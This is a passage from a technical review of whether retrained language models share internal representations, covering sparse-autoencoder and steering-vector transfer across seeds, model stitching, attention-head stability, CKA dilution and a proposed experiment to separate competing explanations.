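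Comparing individual features is a stricter test. McCann ran the same autoencoder on activations from different seeds and correlated each feature's values across tokens. After rotation, the average correlation on Pythia was between 0.25 and 0.44, depending on the site, and between 15% and 51% of features exceeded 0.5. McCann concludes from this that rotation accounts for most of the difference between seeds. That seems generous, since even a correlation of 0.44 explains only about a fifth of a feature's variance. Some of the mismatch may come from the autoencoder, because a small error in an activation can switch a feature on or off. Even so, researchers who know what a feature means in one seed can't assume that it responds to the same tokens in another.

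One result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the models' coordinates differ by a random rotation. McCann trained a separate autoencoder on each Pythia seed and compared their decoder directions without rotating them. The average cosine between a direction and its best match was 0.91 to 0.93. McCann presents this as a warning that matching decoders do not guarantee a working transfer. But each decoder has to reconstruct activations in its own model's coordinates, so if those coordinates differed by a random rotation, the best match among 4,096 directions should have a cosine of only about 0.16. The autoencoders may have started from the same random directions and changed little in training, but the preprint does not explain the discrepancy.

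The toy models also differ in ways that rotating the stream doesn't fix. McCann aligned the weights of four seeds with those of a fifth by searching over rotations and over orders of heads and neurons. The aligned models' outputs were nearly identical to the fifth model's. McCann then replaced the output of each of ten components with its average and measured the effect on the loss. The effects in the fifth model correlated with those in the other four at only 0.52 to 0.69. These estimates are rough, since a correlation across ten components has to exceed 0.63 to be significant at the 5% level. But they are far below the 0.99 standard McCann set in advance.

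An autoencoder can stop working even on later versions of the model it came from. For one Pythia seed, McCann compared the checkpoints at steps 3,000 and 143,000 at a single layer. Explained variance fell from 0.91 to −0.86 when the autoencoder was moved from the earlier checkpoint to the later one, and a rotation raised it to 0.73. In *Features of SAEs are universal*, a LessWrong post about the work, McCann calls this single comparison the most dubious part of the experiment.

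All these models are small. McCann leaves open whether the same account holds for models with 10 billion parameters or more.

### Steering vectors applied to another seed

Researchers add a steering vector, which is a direction in the residual stream, to change a model's output in a chosen way. McCann built three from one Pythia seed, for sentiment, names and the size of numbers. Each was the difference between the average activations on two sets of 20 sentences, such as positive and negative ones. When McCann added them unchanged to other seeds, they altered the predictions 1.8 to 10 times as much as in the original model, measured by KL divergence (how much two probability distributions differ).

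McCann calls this "inverted" transfer and sometimes describes it as steering with the wrong sign. The Pythia measurements can't show that, because KL divergence is never negative and measures how much the predictions changed, not whether they became more positive or more negative. Adding a vector in an irrelevant direction might also change the predictions a lot, and McCann reports no comparison with random vectors of the same length. In the toy models with shared output matrices, a vector for nesting depth did transfer unchanged, presumably because those matrices fix the direction that represents depth.

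McCann states in the abstract that the fitted rotation transfers steering vectors as well as autoencoders, but the preprint reports no test of a rotated steering vector. McCann calls the prediction "confirmed qualitatively" because unrotated vectors fail, but they would fail whether or not rotation helped. In one place, the LessWrong post more cautiously lists improvement from rotation among the predictions that could prove the account wrong.

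### Joining the front of one model to the back of another

Model stitching tests whether one network can use another's activations. A researcher runs the first model up to a chosen layer, passes its activations through a small map called a stitch, and feeds the result into the second model's remaining layers. The researcher trains only the stitch and keeps the weights of both models fixed. Lenc and Vedaldi introduced the method in 2015, and Bansal and others later used it to compare image networks trained from different seeds. McCann's rotation could serve as a stitch, but McCann fed the rotated activations only to an autoencoder, not to the remaining layers of a second model.

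*Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) joined small and large models from the same family. The stitches are affine maps, hP + b, which can stretch and shift activations as well as rotate them. The researchers trained one map in each direction to reproduce the other model's activations, with a penalty when the two maps did not undo each other. The table gives the loss on web text, where lower is better.

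| Models | Small model alone | Large model alone | Small front, large back | Large front, small back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

Chen and colleagues describe these losses as close to those of the original models. That is fair for GPT-2, where joining the small model's early layers to the large model's later layers works about as well as the small model alone. In the other two families, this combination does clearly worse than the small model, and for Gemma its perplexity is 2.5 times that of the intact large model. The large model's later layers evidently depend on something that an affine map can't supply from the small model's activations.

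Mapping the small model's activations into the large model's space and back raised the loss by less than 1%, so the second map nearly reverses the first. This could happen even between unrelated models.

The researchers also used the maps to transfer autoencoders and linear probes between models. An autoencoder transferred from the small model to the large one did better than a random one but worse than one trained on the large model. One reason is that it can use only as many dimensions as the small model has, which for the Pythia pair is 512 out of 768. With further training on Pythia, the transferred autoencoder reached about 90% explained variance with 30% to 50% less computation than training from scratch, including the computation used to fit the stitch. A linear probe from the 70-million-parameter model, applied without further training to mapped activations from the larger one, was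 about as accurate as a probe trained on the larger model, averaged over eight classification tasks.

Chen and colleagues, unlike McCann, tested steering vectors after mapping them. They built vectors that make a Gemma model answer in another language even when the prompt doesn't ask for it, and mapped them between the 2-billion-parameter and 9-billion-parameter models. The mapped vectors worked about as well as ones built in the receiving model for some languages, but hardly worked for others. More common languages tended to transfer better. Vectors for following formatting instructions gave weaker results. The researchers also reset the strength of each vector using target-language text from the receiving model, so the map alone was not enough.

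Features similarly varied in how well they transferred. To separate structural features from semantic ones, the team had a language model rewrite sentences with the same grammar but different content. Features that responded to every version counted as structural, and the rest as semantic. Between the two GPT-2 models, structural features transferred fairly consistently, while semantic ones tended to transfer either very well or poorly. One structural feature in GPT-2 small made a later head attend more to the first token, effectively switching that head off. In GPT-2 medium, it had the same effect on one head but unexpectedly had the opposite effect elsewhere. A direction can therefore keep one role after transfer and gain others, depending on which heads use it.

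### When a successful stitch misleads

A stitch can work even when two networks have learned to use entirely different information. In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) trained one image network to classify plain patches of colour and another to classify grey handwritten digits. They joined the front of the colour network to the back of the digit network and trained the stitch on colour patches. The combined network was 100% accurate at every layer they tried, compared with 99.0% for the digit network on its own task.

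When the researchers replaced the front network's activations with clusters of random noise, one cluster per class, an ImageNet classifier still reached 97% to 100% accuracy from its third block onwards. They also managed to stitch a digit classifier to itself so that it labelled images of 0 as 1, images of 1 as 2 and so on, especially in later layers.

The stitches were very flexible for such an easy task. An affine map in nine or more dimensions can send ten points in general position to any ten targets. If the first network gathers each class into a tight cluster, the stitch only has to send each cluster to where the second network classifies it correctly. Smith and colleagues give clustering as the likely explanation, and found that accuracy fell when they added enough noise to make the clusters overlap.

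*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) shows that training a stitch to predict labels is equivalent to minimising the information about those labels that is usable in the second model's activations but missing from the first's. If colour determines the label, no such information is missing, and the stitch succeeds. The result applies only to one task and one direction, so a good stitch from model A to model B does not guarantee a good one from B to A.

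A failed stitch is also ambiguous, because training may not have found a good map. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025), a reply to Smith and colleagues, argues that the standard method ignores which changes to an input leave each model's representation the same. Its modified method substantially reduced the false matches in image networks.

A stitch between language models is less likely to work by accident. Chen and colleagues required the stitch to reproduce the second model's vector at each token, and the combined model had to predict the next token from tens of thousands of possibilities. An affine map can't assign an arbitrary vector to every context, but it could still exploit cues that usually occur together. Formal text tends to have long sentences, for example, so if one model represents formality and the other represents sentence length,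 a stitch between them might work on ordinary web text but fail on informal text with long sentences. Testing stitches on text where such cues don't occur together would help detect this.

### Heads that exchange roles during training

Researchers can also intervene in one model at many points in its training to see whether a function stays with the same attention heads. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) did this in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* for Pythia models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters over 300 billion tokens of training. At each checkpoint, they searched for a small set of connections that preserved at least 80% of the model's task performance when they replaced the activations on all other connections with those from a misleading prompt.

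One task was to complete sentences such as "After Ann and Tom had lunch, Tom thanked", where the answer is Ann. In the 160-million-parameter model, this takes three steps:

1. Induction heads detect that Tom has occurred before.
2. Other heads use this information to steer later heads away from Tom.
3. Name-mover heads attend to Ann and copy it to the output, while copy-suppression heads make Tom less likely.

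The heads that carried out these steps changed during training, but the model's performance on the tasks remained stable. One head began copying names after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at 30 billion. Successor heads raise the probability of the next item in a series, such as Friday after Thursday. Late in training, the main successor head in layer 5 lost this behaviour just as a head in layer 11 showed more of it.

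To test whether the algorithm changed too, the researchers disabled the heads responsible for each step and compared the effect with that of disabling every component that could have contributed. The heads generally accounted for more than 50% of the total effect, and for more than 70% in the last step. These shares did not shift dramatically when individual heads lost their roles. Results were similar in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, although the larger models also used heads that detect duplicate tokens and the 160-million-parameter model did not. The 70-million-parameter model never learned the task.

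The researchers identified the relevant heads again at each checkpoint, so their measure was designed to stay the same when one head replaced another. It shows that the broad steps persisted, but it could miss small changes in how the model carried them out. Circuits in larger models kept more of the same components over time, though circuits for some tasks changed considerably even late in training. The four tasks were simple, and Tigges and colleagues warn that harder ones may allow more varied algorithms.

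This study compares checkpoints and sizes, not refits. If heads can exchange roles within one run without harming performance, there is little reason to expect the same head to have the same role in separate runs. This is consistent with Bali and colleagues' finding of unstable heads in GPT-style refits.

Later work compares seeds as well as sizes. Trott found consistent timing across seeds, but also found that previous-token heads appeared slightly earlier and became stronger in larger models. The broader comparison by Tigges and colleagues did not reveal this difference in timing. Trott studied only attention patterns, and He and colleagues, who tested five GPT-2 small seeds, established only how many heads were needed to carry the answer. Neither study repeats Tigges and colleagues' step-by-step test, which could show whether retrained models follow the same algorithm through different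 heads.

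## Why residual streams can agree while attention heads differ

Bali and colleagues suggest that their result may arise because the training objective and the shared residual pathway push the stream towards representations that depend little on the seed. They did not test this, and other mechanisms could produce the same contrast. Retrained models may divide the same computation differently among their heads, and some heads may contribute almost nothing. The stream also holds so much content from other sources that one layer's differences hardly affect its CKA. Part of the contrast may not be real, because the researchers scored heads and streams with different measures. Several of these explanations could be true at once, but they predict different results for the attention sublayer's combined update, which lies between the heads and the stream.

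### Different heads with the same sum

Later layers never receive a head's output separately. The attention sublayer adds up its heads, and the update at position i is

Σ_h Σ_j A^h_ij M_h x_j

where A^h is the attention pattern of head h and M_h = W_O W_V is its value-output map, the matrix that turns a token's vector into what the head writes. Training affects the heads only through this sum, so two models can reach the same update with different patterns.

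Suppose a layer has two heads with the same map M, and a later token can read from tokens 1 and 2. In model A, one head gives this token the attention weights (1, 0) and the other gives it (0, 1). In model B, both heads give it (½, ½). The updates are

Model A: Mx₁ + Mx₂

Model B: M(½x₁ + ½x₂) + M(½x₁ + ½x₂) = Mx₁ + Mx₂

The two updates are identical whatever the tokens contain, so CKA between them is 1. But the cosine between the attention patterns (1, 0) and (½, ½) is 0.71, so each head's best match in the other model is only 0.71. If model A has twelve heads that each read a different token, and model B has twelve heads that each read all twelve tokens equally, every best match falls to 1/√12, or 0.29.

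The heads would still differ if we compared their outputs instead of their attention patterns. For example, if x₁ and x₂ are independent and have the same covariance, the linear CKA between Mx₁ and M(½x₁ + ½x₂) is 0.50.

This exchange works only if the maps of heads in the same layer overlap, so the explanation depends on how much they do. In GPT-2 small, each map has a rank of at most 64, so a head can write along at most 64 independent directions. A blend of two maps that read from and write to separate directions can have a rank of up to 128, more than any single head can produce. For heads like these, the updates could be identical for every possible input only if the attention patterns matched too.

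Researchers can test whether attention heads can change without changing the residual stream by replacing the attention patterns of two heads in a single model with the average of both. If the heads share a value-output map, their combined update to the residual stream stays the same. If the maps differ, the update changes and the loss will usually rise.

Image networks provide some evidence that parts can differ while their combined output agrees. *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) reproduces a result for image classifiers similar to AlexNet, trained from different seeds. A linear map from one network predicted another's activations well just before each nonlinear step and much less well just after it. Prediction improved again after the next layer's weights were applied, apparently because they discarded variation specific to each seed. The comparison used the same measure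 at both sites, so a difference in scale cannot explain the pattern. However, the parts were hidden units, not attention heads.

The closest evidence from language models suggests that different heads don't generally add up to the same result. In the grammar experiments of Schulz and colleagues, the attention update, which combines the outputs of all the heads, had a CKA of only about 0.25 between seeds. Those models were tiny, so the result may not hold for GPT-2 small.

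### Heads with little to do

Some heads may differ between seeds because their patterns hardly affect the output. In the eight-head toy model in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, an automated circuit search dropped two heads that each affected the loss by less than 0.0001. The head that counts nesting depth affected it by 23.00.

A few unused heads can lower a layer's average match considerably. If nine of a layer's twelve heads have matches of 0.90 and the three unused heads have matches of 0.30, the layer's stability, which is the average, is 0.75. The layer's update could still be almost the same in every refit.

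Bali and colleagues mention in passing that transformers can contain backup circuitry, which takes over only when the primary circuit fails. On ordinary text, the attention of these backup heads may have little effect on the predictions, so training constrains it weakly. Two refits could therefore have equivalent backup heads whose attention patterns look different until someone disables the primary heads. Duplicate heads do not make refits look different in this way, because the stability score lets several heads match the same head.

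The effect of weight decay fits the idea that some heads contribute little to the model's output. An unused head receives almost no gradient, so under AdamW its query and key weights shrink. As they approach zero, its attention becomes uniform over the available tokens, which is the same pattern in every refit. Plain Adam has no weight decay to push the head towards a common pattern. AdamW could therefore raise average stability without making any useful head easier to reproduce. The size of this effect depends on the strength of the decay and the length of training.

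Two other results from the same experiment count against this explanation. Within a layer, the less stable heads tended to be slightly more important to the model's predictions, whereas unused heads should be unstable and unimportant. The least stable layers were also those whose heads had the most distinct patterns. Neither result is decisive, because the correlations with importance were small and heads with distinct patterns can still write similar information.

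A better test would weight each head's stability by how much the loss rises when researchers replace the head's output with its average output. If unused heads caused the instability, the weighted score would be much higher than the unweighted one. Researchers would have to disable heads in pairs to find backup heads. If one head can replace the other, disabling both will raise the loss by more than the sum of the increases from disabling each alone.

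### How the stream dilutes an update

Even if two models' updates had nothing in common, their streams could have a high CKA, because each stream also contains the token vectors and every earlier update. Suppose the streams of two models are identical before a layer and vary equally along k directions. Each model then adds an update that varies equally along k new directions, with no relation between the two updates. If the update is ρ times as long as the stream it joins, both measured after centring, then

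CKA = 1 / (1 + ρ⁴)

| Length of update relative to stream | CKA between updates | CKA between streams |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1/2 | 0 | 0.94 |
| 1/3 | 0 | 0.99 |
| 1/5 | 0 | 0.998 |

When the unshared part is a third as long as the shared part, it has a ninth of the variance, as in the four-input example that gave a CKA of 0.99. The fourth power appears because linear CKA weights each direction by the square of its variance.

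However, differences accumulate over many layers. Suppose twelve sublayers each add an unrelated update a third as long as the original shared stream, and the updates vary independently. CKA between the streams falls to 0.36 if all the updates use the same k new directions, but only to 0.87 if each uses its own k new directions. But a stream of fixed width soon runs out of new directions.

Dilution can turn moderate agreement between updates into high agreement between streams. Suppose half of each update's variance is common to both models and lies along the stream's original directions, while the other half is unrelated and falls in the same k new directions every time. CKA is then 0.50 between individual updates but 0.86 between the streams after twelve updates. If the updates have nothing in common, dilution cannot keep deep streams alike unless a few very large directions dominate the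 score.

The size of each update relative to the stream therefore matters. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) measured this in Llama 3.1 70B, an 80-layer model, on ten school mathematics problems. They divided the length of each sublayer's update by the length of the stream it joined. This ratio was fairly steady through the first half of the model, fell sharply near the middle, especially for attention, and rose again only in the last few layers.

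They attribute the general trend to normalisation. Because each sublayer normalises its input, all sublayers write vectors of about the same expected length at the start of training, while the stream grows with each update. If the token vector and every update had equal lengths and were at right angles to each other, the nth update would be 1/√n as long as the stream it joined. That ratio is 0.20 for the last of GPT-2 small's 24 sublayers and 0.08 for the last of Llama's 160. A model could compensate by learning larger weights in later layers, but weight decay penalises large weights.

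Dilution should therefore be strongest in the second half of a deep model. It is unclear how well this applies to Bali and colleagues' models, which have at most 12 layers. Length is also an imperfect predictor of CKA, because a large vector that is the same for every token makes the stream longer but does not affect CKA. The updates could therefore account for more of the stream's variance than their relative length suggests.

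Csordás and colleagues also measured the cosine between each update and the residual stream it was added to. A few early layers mostly strengthened what was already present, but most of the remaining layers in the first half had negative cosines, which the researchers interpret as erasing features. From the middle onwards, the cosines were positive again. If the first half erases much of the original token vector, that vector cannot explain why later streams agree. The researchers caution that their reading is simplified, since a cosine does not show whether a layer writes new features while it erases old ones.

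Researchers can test for dilution by subtracting the average stream vector for each token from every occurrence of that token. This removes the similarity that exists only because the models process the same text. If CKA then falls towards the score for the updates, shared token content was hiding the differences. If CKA remains high, the models also represent context similarly.

### What equal predictions imply

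The training objective restricts the end of the stream directly, because the model computes its predictions from the last vector. Let u(x) be that vector for a context x, after the final normalisation, and let g(y) be the vector that the output layer holds for token y. The probability of y is proportional to exp(u(x)·g(y)), so comparing y with some fixed token y₀ gives

log p(y | x) − log p(y₀ | x) = u(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀))

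If a second model with vectors u′ and g′ makes exactly the same predictions, the right-hand side must be the same for both. Now choose as many tokens y as the stream has dimensions, and stack the differences g(y) − g(y₀) as the rows of a matrix G, with G′ for the second model. Then

G u(x) = G′ u′(x)

u(x) = G⁻¹G′ u′(x)

One linear map therefore carries the second model's final vectors onto the first's, for every context. Results of this kind are called identifiability results, because they show how far a model's outputs determine its internals. This one has several conditions:

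- The predictions must be exactly equal on the contexts in question.
- The output layer must be linear and followed by a softmax. (Output biases would add a constant shift to the map.)
- The output vectors must differ in as many independent directions as the stream has dimensions, so that G has an inverse. The smaller models of Bali and colleagues have 48,262 tokens for 512 dimensions, so this is easy to satisfy.
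- The conclusion covers only the final vector, not the layers before it or the heads.

Nearly equal predictions are a much weaker constraint than identical ones. Suppose one model gives a token a probability of one in a million and another gives it one in a billion. Their log probabilities differ by 6.9, which can require a large difference between the final vectors. But the average loss changes by less than 0.00001 nats, too little for training to correct reliably. Two models can therefore have almost the same loss and still differ substantially in directions that matter only for improbable tokens.

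The constraint may extend back through many layers of a deep model. Csordás and colleagues applied Llama's output layer to the residual stream at intermediate depths, a technique called the logit lens. From around the middle of the model, the predictions moved steadily closer to the final ones. Skipping layers in the second half also had little effect on the computations for later tokens. The second half seems mainly to refine the prediction for the current token, so the training objective could constrain much of the residual stream there.

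If the training objective makes residual streams agree, agreement should increase towards the last layer. Agreement that comes from the shared input words should instead be highest at the start and decline as each layer adds its update. Plotting debiased CKA against depth would help separate these explanations, provided every comparison uses the same text and number of tokens. Researchers could also check whether pairs of retrained models with closer predictions have more similar final streams.

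Yamins and Nayebi extend the argument from the output to earlier layers. They call two layers weakly aligned if an affine map turns one into the other, and strongly aligned if individual units match after reordering and rescaling. Suppose two networks agree at one layer. Each ReLU unit just before that layer produces a bend in the network's output wherever the unit's input crosses zero, and an affine map cannot remove or move that bend. The networks can therefore have the same bends only if their units match. The same argument then applies one layer earlier, and so on back through the network.

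This works only for "minimal" networks, in which no unit is redundant. Even then, it can fail for an exceptional set of weights. Choosing weights at random would never produce one of these exceptions, but training conceivably might. Another version covers networks that agree only approximately, but its error bound grows by a constant factor with each layer, so it may become useless after several layers.

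Yamins and Nayebi conclude that attention heads and MLP units should match between minimal transformers that solve the same hard task. The residual stream should match only up to an affine map, with no correspondence between individual coordinates. This is nearly the reverse of what one might expect from Bali and colleagues' finding. If heads really do differ between retrained models, at least one assumption must fail. The models may contain redundant parts, their predictions may not be close enough, or training may favour the exceptional weights. Yamins and Nayebi believe that practical networks use a substantial share of their units, because larger language models keep achieving lower losses, but they acknowledge that this needs to be measured.

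Researchers could test this theory by removing redundant heads from several refits, briefly retraining the pruned models, and measuring stability again. If redundancy caused the instability, the remaining heads should match better across refits. The new scores would need a new baseline, because good matches are less likely to occur by chance when there are fewer candidate heads.

### Equal functions with unequal CKA

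Even a perfect linear relation between two models does not guarantee a high CKA. Yamins and Nayebi prove this with a hidden layer that needs only two kinds of unit, whose activations are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Network A contains M copies of the first kind and one of the second. Network B contains one copy of the first and M of the second. Each network divides its outgoing weights among the copies, so both compute exactly the same function. An invertible linear map relates their hidden layers, but

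CKA = 2M / (M² + 1)

This is 1 for M = 1, 0.20 for M = 10 and 0.02 for M = 100. The number of copies changes how much variance each kind of activity has, but it doesn't change the function.

The same construction with attention heads shows how three measures can disagree. Suppose model A has eleven heads that do one job and one head that does another, while model B has one head for the first job and eleven for the second, again with the output weights divided among the copies. Every head has a perfect counterpart in the other model, so head stability is 1. The combined updates are identical, so their CKA is also 1. But CKA computed on all the heads' internal outputs placed side by side is only 22/122, or 0.18.

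Duplicates cannot distort the residual stream as easily, because its width is fixed and normalisation makes it hard for the rest of a model to compensate when some directions are stretched more than others. But normalisation does not force two retrained models to give each feature the same variance, and the training objective alone determines the final vector only up to a linear map. Any agreement in relative scale must therefore have a cause other than these two.

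Shi and colleagues prove that the training procedure can determine whether representations agree in a linear autoencoder, a network that compresses an input with a matrix E and reconstructs it with a matrix W. For any invertible matrix V, replacing E with VE and W with WV⁻¹ leaves the reconstruction unchanged. All the best solutions for a given sample differ only by such a V, so the task determines the representation only up to V, and CKA depends on how V stretches the representation.

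Under gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the matrix EEᵀ − WᵀW never changes during training. Any initial imbalance between the two layers therefore persists. With a single feature, E and W are just numbers e and w. Perfect reconstruction requires ew = 1, while e² − w² keeps its starting value c, so

e² = (c + √(c² + 4)) / 2

Suppose the autoencoder has two uncorrelated features of equal variance. One run starts with c equal to 3 for the first feature and −3 for the second, and another run starts with the signs reversed. After training, e² is 3.30 for one feature and 0.30 for the other, and the feature with the larger value is different in each run. Both runs reconstruct the input perfectly, but linear CKA between them is only 2/11, or about 0.18.

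More training data does not help, because the initial weights set the imbalance. Weight decay helps because the smallest weights that satisfy ew = 1 are e = w = 1 (up to sign), which give a CKA of 1. For the general case, Shi and colleagues prove that two independently initialized runs almost never reach a CKA of 1 without weight decay. They also prove that the best solutions with weight decay on the same sample all have the same Gram matrix.

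The theorem does not readily explain why weight decay made heads more stable in the experiment by Bali and colleagues. It concerns the relative scale of features within a representation, and exchanging scale between a head's query and key matrices leaves its attention pattern unchanged. The theorem would more naturally predict that weight decay increases the stream's CKA. The experiment did not show this increase, perhaps because normalisation had already limited the stream's scale.

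Shi and colleagues confirmed their main predictions in simulated linear autoencoders, but several of these predictions failed in trained networks that did not meet the theorem's assumptions. For instance, momentum and finite steps change the quantity that ideal gradient descent conserves. The theorem shows that networks computing the same function can have different geometry, but not how much the geometry of two language models will differ.

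The objective can therefore explain why the final streams of two models are linearly related, but explaining why their CKA is high also requires appealing to normalisation or the training procedure. To check whether the streams differ by more than a rotation, researchers can fit a linear map and the best rotation between them on one set of texts, then compare how well each works on another. If the linear map works much better, the models contain the same information at different relative scales.

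### How much of the contrast comes from measurement

The gap between heads and stream could shrink or disappear once both are compared using the same measure and suitable baselines. Untrained heads show how much this might matter. In the published settings for Bali and colleagues' smaller models, the starting weights have a standard deviation of 0.0354, the stream has a width of 512, and each head has 64 dimensions. Each coordinate of a query or key then has a variance of 512 × 0.0354², or 0.64, and the attention scores have a variance of 0.64², or 0.41.

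For two unrelated heads whose attention scores have this variance, the cosine between their attention weights is about exp(−0.41), or 0.66. Choosing the best match from eight candidates raises it slightly. By this estimate, untrained heads would score nearly as high on similarity as the least stable layer of the trained 8-layer model, which scored about 0.70. Untrained heads resemble each other because they all spread their attention widely.

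The trained heads may still match better than chance, because training changes how concentrated attention is, which changes the baseline. A head's stability could even fall during training while the head acquires a real counterpart in every refit. Researchers would therefore also need a baseline from mismatched trained heads.

Using CKA for every comparison would solve the problem of units, but irrelevant activity could still lower the score, as Qian and Pehlevan showed. A single head may carry a lot of activity that other heads cancel or later layers don't use. Low CKA between heads would then exaggerate the difference between models. Linear regression in both directions would help reveal this.

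### An experiment to separate the explanations

The most informative experiment would apply one measure at every stage between a single head and the stream. Bali and colleagues' 8-layer models are a good choice, since 50 refits give 1,225 pairs for each configuration. The experiment could proceed as follows:

1. Choose 100 common words and find 50 texts containing each one, so that there are 5,000 inputs. Use one occurrence per text and avoid the first few positions, where start markers and attention sinks could dominate the result.
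2. In every layer, record the vector each head writes, the attention and MLP updates, and the stream before and after each update.
3. Compute debiased linear CKA between refits at each site. For single heads, report both the best match in the layer and the best one-to-one pairing.
4. Repeat the analysis with linear regression and Procrustes similarity.
5. Repeat it on the baselines described below, including the search for matching heads.

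The right way to compare single heads is by the vectors they write to the residual stream. Applying any invertible 64 × 64 map after a head's W_V and undoing it in W_O doesn't change what the head writes. Two heads that write the same vectors could therefore have a CKA score well below 1 if researchers compared them before the output matrix.

Three baselines would cover most sources of spurious similarity. Comparing untrained copies with different seeds shows how much agreement comes from the architecture and the input words. Comparing only the trained token and position embeddings, without the sublayer updates, shows how much of the stream's score comes from its starting content. A shuffled comparison swaps one model's representations of the same word between texts. This removes agreement about context while keeping agreement about the word, so how far the original score exceeds this baseline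 measures what the models share about context.

The table shows what each explanation predicts after correction for these baselines.

| Explanation | Single heads | Attention update | Residual stream | Additional test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads divide the same work differently | Low | High | High | Averaging the patterns of two heads barely changes the loss |
| Some heads are unused or serve as backups | Low only for heads with little effect | High | High | Weighting heads by their effect raises the average |
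| The stream dilutes differences | Low | Low or moderate | High | Removing each word's average lowers the stream's score |
| The objective constrains the stream | Any value | Higher in late layers | Rises towards the last layer | Refits with closer predictions have closer final streams |
| The measures differ | About the same as the stream | About the same as the stream | About the same as the heads | Mismatched heads have a high cosine |

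The CKA score between models' attention updates best separates the explanations. A score as high as the stream's would mean that the differences between heads disappear when the sublayer sums their outputs, while a score as low as the heads' would mean that they disappear only when the update is added to the stream. An intermediate score would suggest that both steps contribute, and comparing scores across layers would show where each step matters.

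Schulz and colleagues came closest to this design. They used one measure for both attention and MLP updates, but did not include individual heads, residual streams or baselines. Kornblith and colleagues compared updates and streams only by how well CKA identified the corresponding layer. In the toy models of *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, streams agreed more closely than the effects of individual components, but the two were measured on different scales. Csordás and colleagues fitted linear maps between the streams of independently trained shallow and deep Qwen models. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, which supports a linear relation between streams, but the study did not compare heads.
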